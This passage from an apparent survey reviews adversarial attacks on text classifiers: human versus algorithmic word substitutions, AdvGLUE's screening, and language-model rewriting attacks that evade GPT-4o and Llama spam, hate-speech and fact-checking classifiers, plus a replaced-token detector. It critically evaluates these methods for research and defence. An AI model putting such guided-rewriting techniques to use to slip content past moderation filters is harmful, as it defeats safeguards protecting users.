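|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 0.50 | 7.5% | 10.9 | 34.7% |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | −0.16 | 6.9% | 3,558 | 37.1% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 0.67 | 8.4% | 515 | 56.5% |
| BAE-R | 43.0% | 82% | 0.20 | 4.0% | 293 | 92.4% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 0.17 | 5.4% | 140,956 | 22.4% |

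The sentiment column covers the texts that fooled the classifier. The next three columns cover only those that also kept their sentiment, and the last column covers all 170 reviews, including the failed attempts.

People did worst on sentiment. Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of reviews for which each attacker fooled the classifier and kept the sentiment. Excluding texts that raters found exactly neutral, this share is about 28% for people, 33% for the genetic attack, 35% for BAE-R, 82% for SememePSO and 92% for TextFooler.

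The workers' texts kept the original sentiment 58% of the time when they fooled the classifier and 90% of the time when they didn't. The task itself is therefore part of the problem, because attackers who see the classifier's response after every round can end up reversing the sentiment even without a language model. But TextFooler's 93% shows that this isn't inevitable, at least in film reviews of ordinary length.

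People can also do better than the workers' 58%. Mozes and colleagues paid the workers a fixed $12.40 and expected the work to take less than an hour, but the main task took 111 minutes on average. Some workers may have settled for loose synonyms so they could finish.

The sentiment ratings measure only whether each review kept its label, because no one compared the altered reviews with the originals. Mozes and colleagues, however, describe the ratings as a test of whether the changes preserve meaning.

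Mozes and colleagues found no significant difference in naturalness between people's successful texts and those of any attack. But the figure for people comes from only about 48 texts. The confidence interval for the comparison with BAE-R includes both a large difference in BAE-R's favour and a smaller one in people's favour, so the study doesn't establish that the two are equally natural.

LanguageTool counted an average of 10.8 errors per review before the BAE-R attack and 15.0 after it. Dyrmishi and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with BAE introducing errors less often than most attacks. Failed attempts explain some of the difference, since BAE-R failed on more than half of the reviews and changed 9.6% of the words in those. It also inserted non-words, such as "liest" in place of "dullest". The TextAttack fault that made the library try the least probable words first may have contributed,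 but Mozes and colleagues don't say which version they used.

People needed 10.9 queries per successful text, compared with hundreds or thousands for the algorithms. The figure for people leaves out the queries that the web page used to colour the words, whereas the counts for TextFooler and BAE-R include the many queries they use to rank words. Colouring a 215-word review once takes about 215 queries, which would bring the total for people close to BAE-R's 293. People would still need far fewer queries than the genetic attack or SememePSO, but each review took a person nearly half an hour.

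### One review with seven changes

One of the reviews recommends a film to anyone who has trouble sleeping and calls it one of the dullest the reviewer has ever seen. A worker made seven changes:

| Original word | Worker's replacement |
|---|---|
| trouble | difficulty |
| sleeping | resting |
| nap | break |
| neat | clever |
| sweet | delightful |
| boggles | amazes |
| dullest | simplest |

The classifier's answer changed from negative to positive. Raters gave the new version 4.3 for naturalness, compared with 4.5 for the original. Their sentiment score fell from 1.9 to 1.4, so they thought the new version was, if anything, more negative, and the classifier's new answer was wrong.

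The example shows that a person can find natural-sounding substitutions that fool this classifier and keep the label. It doesn't show that such substitutions exist for every review, or that people usually find them. It's also doubtful whether these substitutions preserve the meaning. "Difficulty" is a good replacement for "trouble", but a simple film isn't necessarily dull.

TextFooler fooled the classifier on the same review by changing one word, "dullest", to "neatest". "One of the neatest movies" is praise, but raters gave the whole review a sentiment score of 1.0, the most negative possible. The review still recommends the film as a cure for insomnia, so the negative label is still correct even though the replacement reverses the word's meaning.

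Mozes and colleagues suggest that replacing single words may be too restrictive even for people, and that attackers may need to rewrite whole phrases to produce valid texts.

### How annotators screened AdvGLUE

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, had people check texts written by algorithms to build AdvGLUE, a benchmark for comparing how well classifiers resist attacks. It covers five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests: sentiment in film reviews (SST-2), whether two questions on the website Quora mean the same thing (QQP), whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), and two kinds of textual entailment (MNLI and RTE).

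Wang and colleagues used 14 sources of difficult texts. Five are word-level attacks: TextFooler, BERT-Attack, SememePSO, TextBugger (which introduces typing errors), and CompAttack (which combines several kinds of change). Three rewrite or rearrange sentences. The remaining six add distracting material, such as random web addresses, or consist of examples from human writers and templates. Wang and colleagues considered these six already valid and screened only the output of the other eight.

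A word-level text had to pass four tests:

1. The attack generated the text against one of three victims (BERT, RoBERTa or a group of RoBERTa models), and the text also had to fool the other two.
2. The attack could have changed no more than 15% of the words.
3. At least four of five annotators had to give the text the same label.
4. That label had to match the original one.

Annotators had to label at least 85% of unaltered practice examples correctly to take part. Of 100 candidates for each task, 70 qualified for sentiment but only 33 for MNLI.

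The table shows how much of each attack's successful output Wang and colleagues discarded. The "by annotators" columns are calculated from their figures for each stage and cover only the texts that passed the two automatic tests.

| Attack | Sentiment, rejected in all | Sentiment, rejected by annotators | MNLI, rejected in all | MNLI, rejected by annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 90.0% | 22% | 87.1% | 35% |
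| TextFooler | 90.6% | 63% | 97.6% | 78% |
| SememePSO | 90.7% | 65% | 95.6% | 77% |
| CompAttack | 86.6% | 50% | 95.5% | 83% |
| BERT-Attack | 89.8% | 52% | 96.1% | 80% |

Across the five tasks, the total share rejected for BERT-Attack ranged from 89.8% for sentiment to 98.3% for pairs of questions.

Wang and colleagues' detailed figures don't support the claim in their abstract that around 90% of adversarial examples change the original meaning or mislead annotators. On sentiment, 66.9% of BERT-Attack's texts failed because they did not fool all three victim models, and another 12.0% because the attack had changed too many words. A text that fools BERT but not RoBERTa may still be a good adversarial example. Annotators read only the remaining 21% of texts and rejected about half of them.

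Some untouched texts would fail the same tests. A majority vote of qualified annotators matched the original label on 95% of untouched sentiment sentences and 85% of untouched MNLI pairs. But this accounts for only a small part of the high rejection rates of 52% and 80%.

The annotators were much more tolerant of TextBugger, probably because readers can tell that "fo01ish" means "foolish". They rejected BERT-Attack's sentiment texts slightly less often than TextFooler's, although readers in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study found that BERT-Attack changed the label more often than TextFooler did. Some of this difference may be because Wang and colleagues ran BERT-Attack with an antonym filter, which the TextAttack version lacks.

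### What a filtered benchmark can show

A filtered benchmark shows that an attack can produce valid texts, but not how often it does. Suppose one attack produces 100 texts and another produces 1,000, and 80 from each are valid. If annotators remove every invalid text, each attack contributes 80 examples to the benchmark. Someone who sees only the benchmark can't tell that 80% of the first attack's texts were valid, but only 8% of the second's.

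The rejection figures give only a rough idea of how often an attack finds a text that keeps its label. BERT-Attack changed the victims' answers on 39.8% of the sentiment sentences, and its texts for 4.0% of the sentences passed all the tests. It therefore found a text that kept its label for at least about 4% of the sentences, and probably for more, because the automatic tests must have removed some valid texts too.

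The annotators' 52% doesn't necessarily apply to the texts they never saw. If an attack turns a positive sentence into a negative one, any competent classifier should change its answer, so requiring a text to fool three classifiers may have favoured invalid texts. The limit on changed words probably had the opposite effect by removing the most heavily altered texts.

Texts could also survive the screening without preserving the original meaning or being grammatical. In one surviving text from BERT-Attack, "far less funny than the original" became "far smaller funny than the original". In another, a woman flings back the left side of her "sleeve" instead of her "coat". Wang and colleagues deliberately kept texts with grammar errors if the annotators agreed on the label. The benchmark is therefore compatible with Hauser and colleagues' estimate that fewer than 2% of BERT-Attack's successes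 preserve meaning.

Filtering also affects the accuracy scores. To estimate human accuracy, Wang and colleagues picked one annotator's answer at random for each surviving text and compared it with the majority label. The average was 85% to 92%, depending on the task, and 78% to 92% for BERT-Attack's texts. But at least four of the five annotators had agreed on every surviving text, so the expected score could not be below 80%, and it is weak evidence of how a new reader would do.

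Every text that people screened for AdvGLUE had already fooled BERT and RoBERTa models. Part of the gap between people and classifiers therefore comes from choosing texts that people found easy and classifiers got wrong. A large version of BERT averaged 85.8% on GLUE and 33.7% on AdvGLUE, which is worse than random guessing. DeBERTa, the best model in the 2021 tests, fell from 92.7% to 60.9%.

BERT scored 45.2% and DeBERTa 68.0% on the texts generated by BERT-Attack. Those texts make up only 324 of AdvGLUE's 4,978 test examples, so an overall AdvGLUE score is a poor measure of how well a classifier resists attacks that use masked language models.

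### Later models on AdvGLUE

The top score on AdvGLUE's online leaderboard is 65.5%, from July 2022. *DecodingTrust* (2023) reports higher scores for two large language models, 78.4% for GPT-4 and 67.4% for GPT-3.5, using the best of three prompts for each. GPT-4's accuracy on the unaltered texts was 88.3%, so the changes lowered it by about 10 points. This is a much smaller drop than BERT's, but no one had selected the texts for their ability to fool GPT-4.

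GPT-4 gave the wrong answer on 23.7% of BERT-Attack's texts, and GPT-3.5 on 31.0%. *DecodingTrust* calls these attack success rates, but they also include texts that the models would have got wrong without any changes.

To make a harder test, the same project created AdvGLUE++ by running five word-level attacks, including BERT-Attack, against the open language models Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. GPT-4's average accuracy fell to between 55.6% and 63.3%, depending on which model the attacks targeted. GPT-4 was wrong 52.3% of the time on the texts that BERT-Attack generated against Alpaca.

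Wrong labels may explain part of these lower scores. The project's description of how it generated AdvGLUE++ doesn't mention human screening. On pairs of questions, GPT-4 scored 92.2% on AdvGLUE but only 23.1% on the AdvGLUE++ texts that targeted Alpaca. Guessing between the two possible answers would give about 50%. One explanation is that many of the changes altered whether the questions meant the same thing, so GPT-4 was right and the stored label was wrong. This is more plausible because AdvGLUE's annotators had rejected about 83% of the question pairs from BERT-Attack that they read.

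Researchers still use both AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) includes both in its tests of more than 50 language models and reports that GPT-4o was susceptible to adversarial attacks. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) uses AdvGLUE++ to test compressed language models, and *SafeLM* (2026) uses AdvGLUE to test a method of training models across many separate computers.

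The most recent scores, from February 2026, are on Wizwand's *Adversarial Robustness on AdvGLUE (test)*, a page that collects results from other sources. The best is 76.7, for a model based on Qwen2.5-7B, while the best model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 50.3. These scores don't indicate how the strongest models of 2026 would do, because both models are small open ones and an aggregator's figures are weaker evidence than a published experiment. New scores are also harder to interpret because the AdvGLUE team released the test set with its annotations in January 2024, so models trained since then may have seen the answers.

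## Large language models as editors

Mozes and colleagues suspected that attackers might have to rewrite whole phrases, because even people had too few options when replacing single words. Instruction-following language models such as ChatGPT and GPT-4o can do this. They write text one token at a time, and their developers train them further to carry out written requests. An attacker can give one of them a whole review, point to a word and ask for a replacement that keeps the meaning. In one small test, readers preferred the results to BAE's. Attacks that rewrite whole messages succeed more often, but researchers have mostly relied on another language model to judge whether the meaning stayed the same.

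### What the instruction adds

BAE and BERT-Attack choose replacements from the words BERT predicts for a position, which can include "bad" when the original word is "good". An instruction-following model can be given the word and the text around it and asked for a synonym, in which case "bad" would be a wrong answer.

An instructed model can also return text of any length. It can reorder a sentence, replace an idiom or split a claim in two, while each of CLARE's edits fills one gap.

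Asking a model for synonyms helps only if it can tell them from opposites, which BERT could not do reliably even when a prompt named the relation. The attacker also keeps whichever output changes the classifier's answer. If a model suggests 15 words and 14 are good synonyms, the attack may well use the other one, because changing a text's meaning often changes the classifier's answer.

### Asking for synonyms

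Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models*, keep the usual rank-and-replace procedure and change only where the words come from. (They are a different team from the one that built AdvGLUE.) Their attack, LLM-Attack, works as follows:

1. Replace each word in turn with an unknown token and rank the words by how far the classifier's confidence falls.
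2. Ask a large language model, ChatGLM-Pro, for 15 synonyms of an important word as the sentence uses it, with the closest in meaning first.
3. Discard words with the wrong part of speech or a word vector too far from the original's, and texts with a USE similarity below 0.9.
4. Try the remaining words on the classifier, changing at most 40% of the text.

Unlike BAE, the attack never changes pronouns or names. In one review, BAE changed the film title "Stupid Teenagers Must Die" to "Stupid Teenagers I Died". Wang and colleagues accept that USE is poor at spotting antonyms, but they use it mainly to catch replies in which the language model returned something other than a list of words.

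Wang and colleagues tested the attacks on BERT, using 500 texts from each of three review datasets. They ran the older attacks twice, once with each attack's original settings and once with LLM-Attack's filters. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Attack | One-sentence film reviews | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, original settings | 89.8% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| TextFooler, same filters | 31.4% | 76.0% | 66.2% |
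| BAE, original settings | 59.2% | 67.5% | 58.8% |
| BAE, same filters | 16.2% | 36.4% | 21.4% |
| LLM-Attack | 25.5% | 53.7% | 42.3% |

With the same filters, the large language model supplied more usable words than BERT did. TextFooler still succeeded most often, probably because it has up to 50 candidates per word, all from the vectors that the filter checks.

Two people then read texts that had fooled BERT, all generated with the strict filters.

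| Texts | Given the expected label | Thought computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 90.2% | Not reported |
| TextFooler | 78.3% | 56.5% |
| BAE | 77.2% | 39.1% |
| LLM-Attack | 89.1% | 13.0% |

Every percentage in the table matches a whole number of judgements out of 92, which would fit two readers each judging 46 texts per attack. If so, LLM-Attack leads BAE on labels by 82 judgements to 71, a gap that could be partly luck. Its lead on suspicion, 12 judgements against 36, is much harder to explain by luck. A set this small probably contains only texts on which all three attacks succeeded, and these may be unusually easy to alter.

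BAE's 77.2% is well above the 55.4% that Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy found for it. The readers and texts were different, but if antonyms caused most of BAE's problems, its figure should rise, because the word-vector filter removes many antonyms.

The evidence on meaning is weaker than the evidence on labels. The two readers and, separately, GPT-4 picked which of three versions of each text best preserved its meaning, and the readers and GPT-4 each chose LLM-Attack's version more than half the time. But the best of three versions may still not be faithful to the original, and the paper's definition of this measure refers to "understandability", which is a different property.

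Readers may choose a rewrite as the best of several even when its wording is unnatural, as one printed example shows. The original review says patient viewers will be "rewarded with some fine acting". BAE, with its original settings, changed "fine" to "bad". TextFooler wrote "recompense with some wondrous acting". LLM-Attack wrote "advantaged with some fine acting", which both readers chose as the best. This version keeps the praise, so BERT's changed label was an error, but few people would write "advantaged" there.

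### Rewriting messages to fool a language model

In the older studies, the target was a classifier trained on thousands of labelled texts. Many people now use zero-shot classification, in which they describe the task to a general language model without giving it any examples. The model may return only a label, in which case an attacker has no confidence scores for ranking words.

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, attack zero-shot classifiers built on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, both released in 2024. One language model explains what probably led the classifier to its answer, turns that explanation into guidance for an edit, rewrites the message, and scores the new text from 1 to 10 for similarity to the original. If the classifier keeps its label or the score is too low, the attack feeds both results back and tries again, for up to eight rounds. A cheaper version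 skips the explanation and the tailored guidance. On GPT-4o, the full version cost about 7 cents per text and the cheaper one 1.5 cents.

The success rates in the table are for the full version, with the same model as both classifier and editor. The similarity columns show the averages for each model's texts.

| Texts | GPT-4o: success | USE | Model's own score | Llama-3-70B: success | USE | Model's own score |
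|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 0.50 | 7.7 | 63.5% | 0.43 | 6.9 |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 96.8% | 0.52 | 8.6 | 98.9% | 0.10 | 7.7 |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 0.46 | 7.6 | 86.0% | 0.27 | 7.7 |
| False political claims | 65.5% | 0.65 | 8.3 | 100% | 0.69 | 8.0 |

Each row of the table is based on only about 100 texts. Sultana and colleagues also ran PromptAttack, a 2023 method that asks a language model for typing errors, synonyms or paraphrases without telling it what to target. It never succeeded on more than 1.2% of texts. Edits guided by the likely reasons for a classifier's decision often fooled these classifiers, while small unguided edits almost never did.

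They had no human raters, but they looked through the output themselves and found that rewritten hate speech and toxic comments often seemed less aggressive than the originals. In one tweet, the writer rates someone on a scale of 1 to 10 and uses a slur for her. The rewrite keeps the rating but calls her "this person". The guidance for that edit was to write a respectful version without offensive language. If the editor follows this guidance, the tweet is no longer hateful and the classifier is right to change its answer, so the success rates may include cases where the classifier made no mistake.

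The tweet still gives a person a score, which some readers would find demeaning, so this case is arguable. Sultana and colleagues also have evidence that automatic filters react too strongly to single words. A widely available toxicity scorer gave 0.966 to a sentence advising people not to use a slur. A classifier that depends this heavily on slurs would make real errors once an editor removed the slurs. Only readers could judge how many of the 97% of successes on hateful tweets are errors of this kind.

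A rewritten toxic comment can repeat every point of the original complaint but leave out the insults. A reader might agree that the two versions say the same thing and still label them differently. Toxicity labels depend partly on tone, so a similarity score that ignores tone can't show that the label is unchanged. The earlier attacks on film reviews usually had the opposite problem, because a replacement often changed the meaning but not the label.

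A different problem with the false political claims is that a rewrite may no longer be false. One claim held that Congressman David Cicilline was responsible for a federal loan guarantee to the failed solar company Solyndra. The rewrite says only that he supported the guarantee, which could be true even though the original claim is false. Sultana and colleagues also report that the editor sometimes added fictional scenarios to such claims and that the similarity checker still gave the results high scores.

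They then tested the texts that had fooled one model on classifiers not used in the attack. All the successful hate-speech texts fooled the new classifier too. The paper presents this as strong transferability, but the same thing would happen if the texts were no longer hateful, since any competent classifier should then change its answer. BERT-Attack's altered entailment pairs raised the same doubt.

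Spam gives a better idea of what an attacker could achieve, because a spam message is useless unless it still gets the reader to act. Attacks on spam classifiers succeeded less often, about 47% to 64% of the time across two datasets, and the language model often replaced links and phone numbers with placeholders. Sultana and colleagues note that a real sender could restore the links and numbers, but they don't report how the classifier would label the completed message.

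### Rewriting whole claims

In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) attack fact-checking systems, which look for evidence about a claim and then judge it true or false. One copy of GPT-4o rewrites the claim, and another revises the first one's instructions after each failure. The attack has access only to the verdict and may query the system up to ten times. A rewrite must also pass two similarity tests, a check by GPT-4o that the core assertion is unchanged, and a check by the smaller GPT-4o-mini for grammar and readability.

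Three of the four attacked systems search the web and use a language model to evaluate the results. The fourth, ClaimBuster, is an older system that matches keywords.

| System | Rewriting, revised instructions | Rewriting, fixed instructions | CLARE | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifact | 40.3% | 35.9% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| ICL | 30.4% | 20.1% | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| Perplexity | 20.0% | 14.6% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
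| ClaimBuster | 97.0% | 95.0% | 26.6% | 23.9% |

The figures for CLARE and TextFooler are a poor guide to how well word replacement works on such systems. Both attacks need confidence scores, which the fact-checkers don't give, so Bethany and colleagues ran them against a substitute RoBERTa classifier and submitted the altered texts to the real systems. They also limited the attacks to ten queries, far fewer than either normally needs.

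Bethany and colleagues acknowledge the unequal access. They argue that the version with fixed instructions shows that most of the gap comes from rewriting, but that version also queries the real system, so it can't separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of access. They could have separated the two by developing rewrites against the RoBERTa substitute and then submitting them to the real system. The 97% against ClaimBuster also needs a caveat, because they counted a reply of "not enough information" as a wrong answer.

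GPT-4o's successful rewrites are 28% to 54% longer than the original claims and score at college level on a standard readability formula, up from about eighth grade. They are nevertheless more fluent as measured by perplexity, which is 73 to 111, compared with 207 for the originals.

The rewrites also contain hedging words, such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially", much more often than the originals. Bethany and colleagues class this as a change of style, but in fact-checking it can change the correct verdict. If a senator didn't take money but someone reported that she did, "The senator took the money" is false, while "The senator reportedly took the money" is true. A fact-checker that calls the second claim true may be reading it correctly.

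Three annotators judged whether rewrites kept the meaning of the original claims, using 200 pairs from a separate validation set. Bethany and colleagues used these judgements to set the thresholds for the two similarity measures, but they note that nobody rated the rewrites that fooled the systems. Agreement among the annotators was 1.0 on coherence but 0.61 on meaning, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

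### When a language model judges the meaning

Sultana and colleagues have a good reason for using a model as judge, which is that other similarity measures can give high scores to sentences with opposite meanings. In their example, one sentence calls a project a complete success that exceeded all expectations, and the other calls it a complete failure that fell short of them. USE gives the pair a similarity of 0.82, and BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their vectors, gives 0.96. GPT-4o rates the pair 1 out of 10.

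They also show the opposite error. A spam message announcing important news from customer service became a polite note about a change to the reader's monthly bill, with the same number to call. An announcement and an imaginary subscription don't mean the same thing, but both messages serve the sender's purpose, and USE gave the pair only 0.29. The weakness that Chiang and Lee found in USE on single-word changes therefore carries over to larger rewrites, where a score that follows shared words can also be far too low.

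Language models can also misjudge rewrites. Llama-3-70B gave high scores to spam rewrites that were much shorter than the originals and contained only fragments of them. The lighter version of the attack produced many of these, and its success rate for spam on Llama was 74%, compared with 64% for the full version. Sultana and colleagues therefore recommend GPT-4o as the judge. Llama's results for hateful tweets are also questionable, because the average score was 7.7 out of 10 while the average USE similarity was 0.10. USE is unreliable, but a value that low suggests that little of the original wording remained.

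The attack also puts the judge under pressure, because it keeps trying until a text passes. Suppose that a judge wrongly accepts 5% of rewrites that change the meaning, and that the editor produces *n* such rewrites. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^n$$

That is 34% for eight attempts and 40% for ten. A judge that looks accurate on ordinary pairs can therefore approve many bad texts in an attack. Real attempts are not independent, and the attack passes the similarity results back to the editor. This feedback could lead the judge to approve even more bad texts by steering later rewrites towards whatever it tends to overlook.

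If the editor and judge are the same model, or come from the same developer, they have probably learned from much the same text and may miss the same errors. A model that treats "reportedly" as a matter of style will add the word when it edits and accept it when it judges. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge this risk and point to their two other similarity measures as a safeguard. But both compare vectors, and vector measures are weakest on small changes like this one.

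In most of the experiments by Sultana and colleagues, GPT-4o was the classifier as well as the judge. It then rated two messages as alike but classified only one of them as spam. One of these answers may be wrong, but the set-up gives no way to tell which. Morris raised the same objection to sentence encoders, and it is harder to answer when one model does both jobs.

The wording of the question may matter for models too. Sultana and colleagues ask their model how similar two texts are, a question Morris and colleagues advise against asking people. Models may also judge odd text differently from people. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) compared models' and people's judgments of news titles altered by word-replacement attacks, and points out that few such texts may have appeared in a model's training data.

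### Word lists are still in use

Some attacks still take replacement words from older sources instead of large language models. The evolutionary attack Singh and colleagues published in June 2026, for example, uses counter-fitted vectors. They compared it with BAE and with A2T, a 2021 attack that also uses counter-fitted vectors. They describe BERT-Attack but did not run it, so their results can't show whether BERT-Attack is stronger than BAE. The table gives each classifier's accuracy.

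| Texts | Classifier | No attack | BAE | A2T | Evolutionary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence film reviews | Convolutional network | 76.8% | 27.6% | 44.3% | 5.8% |
| | Recurrent network | 77.9% | 25.0% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| | BERT | 84.2% | 36.5% | 59.8% | 19.5% |
| AG News | Convolutional network | 91.6% | 73.9% | 82.2% | 56.9% |
| | Recurrent network | 91.6% | 73.5% | 77.5% | 62.1% |
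| | BERT | 95.1% | 81.6% | 82.9% | 73.2% |

BAE did more damage than A2T in every row. Their average USE similarity scores for BERT on film reviews were similar, at 0.85 for BAE and 0.87 for A2T, but the printed examples differ more. In a review that called a film "powerful", A2T changed the word to "emphatic" and BAE changed it to "short". Another review listed the "tears" that cascade over the screen, which A2T changed to "sobs" and BAE to "greed".

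Nobody rated these few examples, but they fit what Hauser and colleagues' raters thought of BAE. Replacements from the vector lists can also be wrong. A2T changed the day of a Senate vote from Wednesday to Thursday, and the evolutionary attack replaced "figures" with "numerals" in "figures from the real-life story".

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) return to such lists in *HQA-VLAttack*, an attack on vision-language models, which match pictures with captions. The attack alters the picture slightly and replaces one word of the caption so that the model no longer finds the right match. They object that a masked language model relies only on context, so it may fill the gap in "I ___ you" with either "love" or "hate". They instead choose words whose counter-fitted vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.4 to the original word's, and use BERT-Attack's method only for words that have no counter-fitted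 vector.

The objection is sound for BAE but less accurate for BERT-Attack, which leaves "love" visible. A threshold of 0.4 also doesn't guarantee the same meaning, since raters rejected most of TextFooler's replacements, which had to meet a stricter threshold. The attack picks the passing word that makes the caption match its picture least, which is likely to favour the loosest synonyms.

When Liu and colleagues removed the counter-fitted vectors, the attack became less successful. Hauser and colleagues had found the reverse with text classifiers, where requiring related vectors made BERT-Attack much less successful. The difference may be because the newer attack's vector list has no fixed length, while its BERT-Attack fallback offers only ten words. Liu and colleagues measured retrieval failures, so their results don't show whether the captions kept their meaning.

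*SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, is an attack on text classifiers that also chooses from synonym sets. It uses several substitute models to develop altered texts, then submits a selection of them to the target classifier. The attack counts as successful if any of them changes the classifier's answer, so its success rates aren't comparable with those of an attack that submits only one text.

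### What people have checked

The claims that these attacks preserve meaning rest on quite different evidence:

| Attack | People | Similarity measures | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Attack, by Wang and colleagues | Two readers gave labels and chose the best version | USE and word vectors, as filters | GPT-4 chose the best version |
| Guided rewriting, by Sultana and colleagues | The authors' own inspection | USE and BERTScore, reported only | The editing model scored similarity |
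| Claim rewriting, by Bethany and colleagues | Three annotators, on other pairs | Two vector measures, as filters | GPT-4o checked the core claim |
| Evolutionary attack, by Singh and colleagues | None | USE, reported only | None |
| Caption attack, by Liu and colleagues | None in the main experiments | Word vectors, as a filter | None |

Some findings about masked-model edits also apply to the newer attacks. An attack that searches for texts a classifier will relabel still tends to find texts that deserve a new label, as the softened tweets show. Dyrmishi and colleagues could estimate how often this happens with BAE and CLARE because hundreds of people had labelled the texts. The rate for the newer attacks is unknown because no comparable group has labelled the rewrites by GPT-4o or Llama-3-70B.

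These studies also lacked the separate questions about each change that Hauser and colleagues asked. Such questions may not be possible for a rewritten sentence, because there are no matching pairs of words to show. A rater could instead list the claims in the original and check each against the rewrite, which would catch an added "reportedly".

The most favourable human result comes from *PromptRobust* (2023), which attacked a different kind of text, the instructions that people give to language models. Five evaluators compared 100 altered instructions with the originals and judged at least 85% acceptable as equivalent in meaning. The researchers had adjusted each attack's settings to protect the meaning, and the sample mixed changes to characters, words and whole phrasings. The result shows that readers will accept edited instructions when the settings are chosen carefully enough, but not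 how they would judge a spam message or a political claim that an attack had rewritten until a classifier labelled it differently.

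## Detecting and resisting fluent substitutions

In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers suspected only about half of BAE's texts. A program may do better, because a word can seem natural to a reader even if people seldom write it in that position. *RTD-Guard* describes a detector that caught about 98% of BAE's texts while wrongly flagging 10% of unaltered ones. The tests did not include BERT-Attack, CLARE or an attacker who knew about the detector.

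### Replaced-token detection

The detector relies on ELECTRA, a language model that Clark and colleagues trained to spot replaced words. The training uses two networks. A small masked language model, the generator, fills gaps at about 15% of the positions in a passage. A larger network, the discriminator, then reads the completed passage and estimates, for every token, the probability that it is original:

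$$D(x,t) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w^{T} h_t)$$

Here h<sub>t</sub> is the discriminator's vector for position t, w is a vector of learned weights, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the generator restores the original token, that token counts as original. With a generator that restored 65% of the hidden tokens, only about 5% of the tokens in a passage would be replacements.

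BAE fills gaps much as ELECTRA's generator does, but it chooses the positions and words that most affect the victim classifier, while the generator fills random positions and favours probable words. *BFClass* (2021) had already used ELECTRA's discriminator to find backdoor triggers, words an attacker plants in training data to control a classifier later.

A short calculation shows which words the discriminator can learn to recognise. Let m be the share of tokens hidden, p(v) the probability that a person writes the word v in this context, and q(v) the probability that the generator does. Ignoring any other replacements in the passage, a perfect discriminator would give v a replacement probability of

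$$\frac{m\,q(v)\,(1-p(v))}{(1-m)\,p(v) + m\,q(v)}$$

Suppose that m is 0.15 and that people and the generator both write "bad" after "the food was" 6% of the time. The probability that "bad" is a replacement is then only 14%. It is 97% for a word that the generator writes 2% of the time and people write 0.01% of the time. The discriminator can therefore recognise words that a small language model produces more often than people do. BAE may often choose such words, because it does not favour the most probable candidates.

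An altered review can match an honest one word for word. A dissatisfied customer could also write "the food was bad", for example, and no program that reads only the text could tell the two reviews apart.

### How the detector works

*RTD-Guard* uses the largest public version of ELECTRA without further training. The detector takes four steps:

1. Compute a replacement probability for every token.
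2. Mask the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
3. Query the victim classifier on the text with and without the masks.
4. Flag the text if the classifier's confidence has changed enough.

If c is the label the classifier gives the unmasked text x, and x<sup>m</sup> is the masked version, the score is

$$S_x = \big(f(x)_c - f(x^m)_c\big)^2$$

The default threshold is 0.09, which corresponds to a change in confidence of 0.3.

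In one example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier changed the story's label from science and technology to world news, with 54% confidence. The detector masked at least part of each new word, along with an unchanged "chief" earlier in the story. The classifier then labeled the story science and technology again with 96% confidence, leaving at most 4% for world news. The score was therefore at least 0.25, well above the threshold.

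The detector doesn't need to find every changed word, because masking some of them can be enough to restore the original label. An attack usually stops as soon as the label flips, so the classifier often gives the new label low confidence. In a sports story with eleven changed words, masking five tokens restored the original label with 98% confidence.

The classifier queries also prevent some false alarms. In an unaltered text, the most suspicious tokens tend to be names and rare words, and masking them usually has little effect on the label. GradMask, an older detector, uses the classifier's gradients to mask the words that most influence its output. In a complaint, one of those words may be "terrible", and masking it lowers the classifier's confidence even if nobody has altered the text.

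### Detection rates

The tests used BERT classifiers and texts from four attacks in the TextAttack library: TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and Morris and colleagues' tightened version of TextFooler. The table gives the share of altered texts that each detector caught at a 10% false-alarm rate.

| Detector | AG News: TextFooler | AG News: BAE | IMDB: TextFooler | IMDB: BAE | Yelp: TextFooler | Yelp: BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
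| GPT-2 perplexity | 69.5% | 23.0% | 43.9% | 23.7% | 39.8% | 17.8% |
| Word frequency | 82.4% | 65.0% | 84.6% | 62.1% | 84.7% | 62.4% |
| RTD-Guard | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% |

Perplexity is barely useful against BAE, since it catches little more than the 10% of texts that random flagging would catch. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) introduced the word-frequency detector. Attacks tend to replace words with others of a different frequency, so the detector swaps rare words for common synonyms to undo the attack. It also does much worse on BAE than on TextFooler.

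BAE's texts are thus harder to detect by fluency or word frequency, but the large ELECTRA model still detects nearly all of them. A much smaller ELECTRA model caught 90.9% of BAE's AG News texts and 96.1% of TextFooler's, which also suggests that BAE's changes are harder to detect.

The old TextAttack fault that favoured improbable words could also have made BAE's texts easy to detect. The frequency detector's weak result is some evidence against this, because that detector should do well on rare words.

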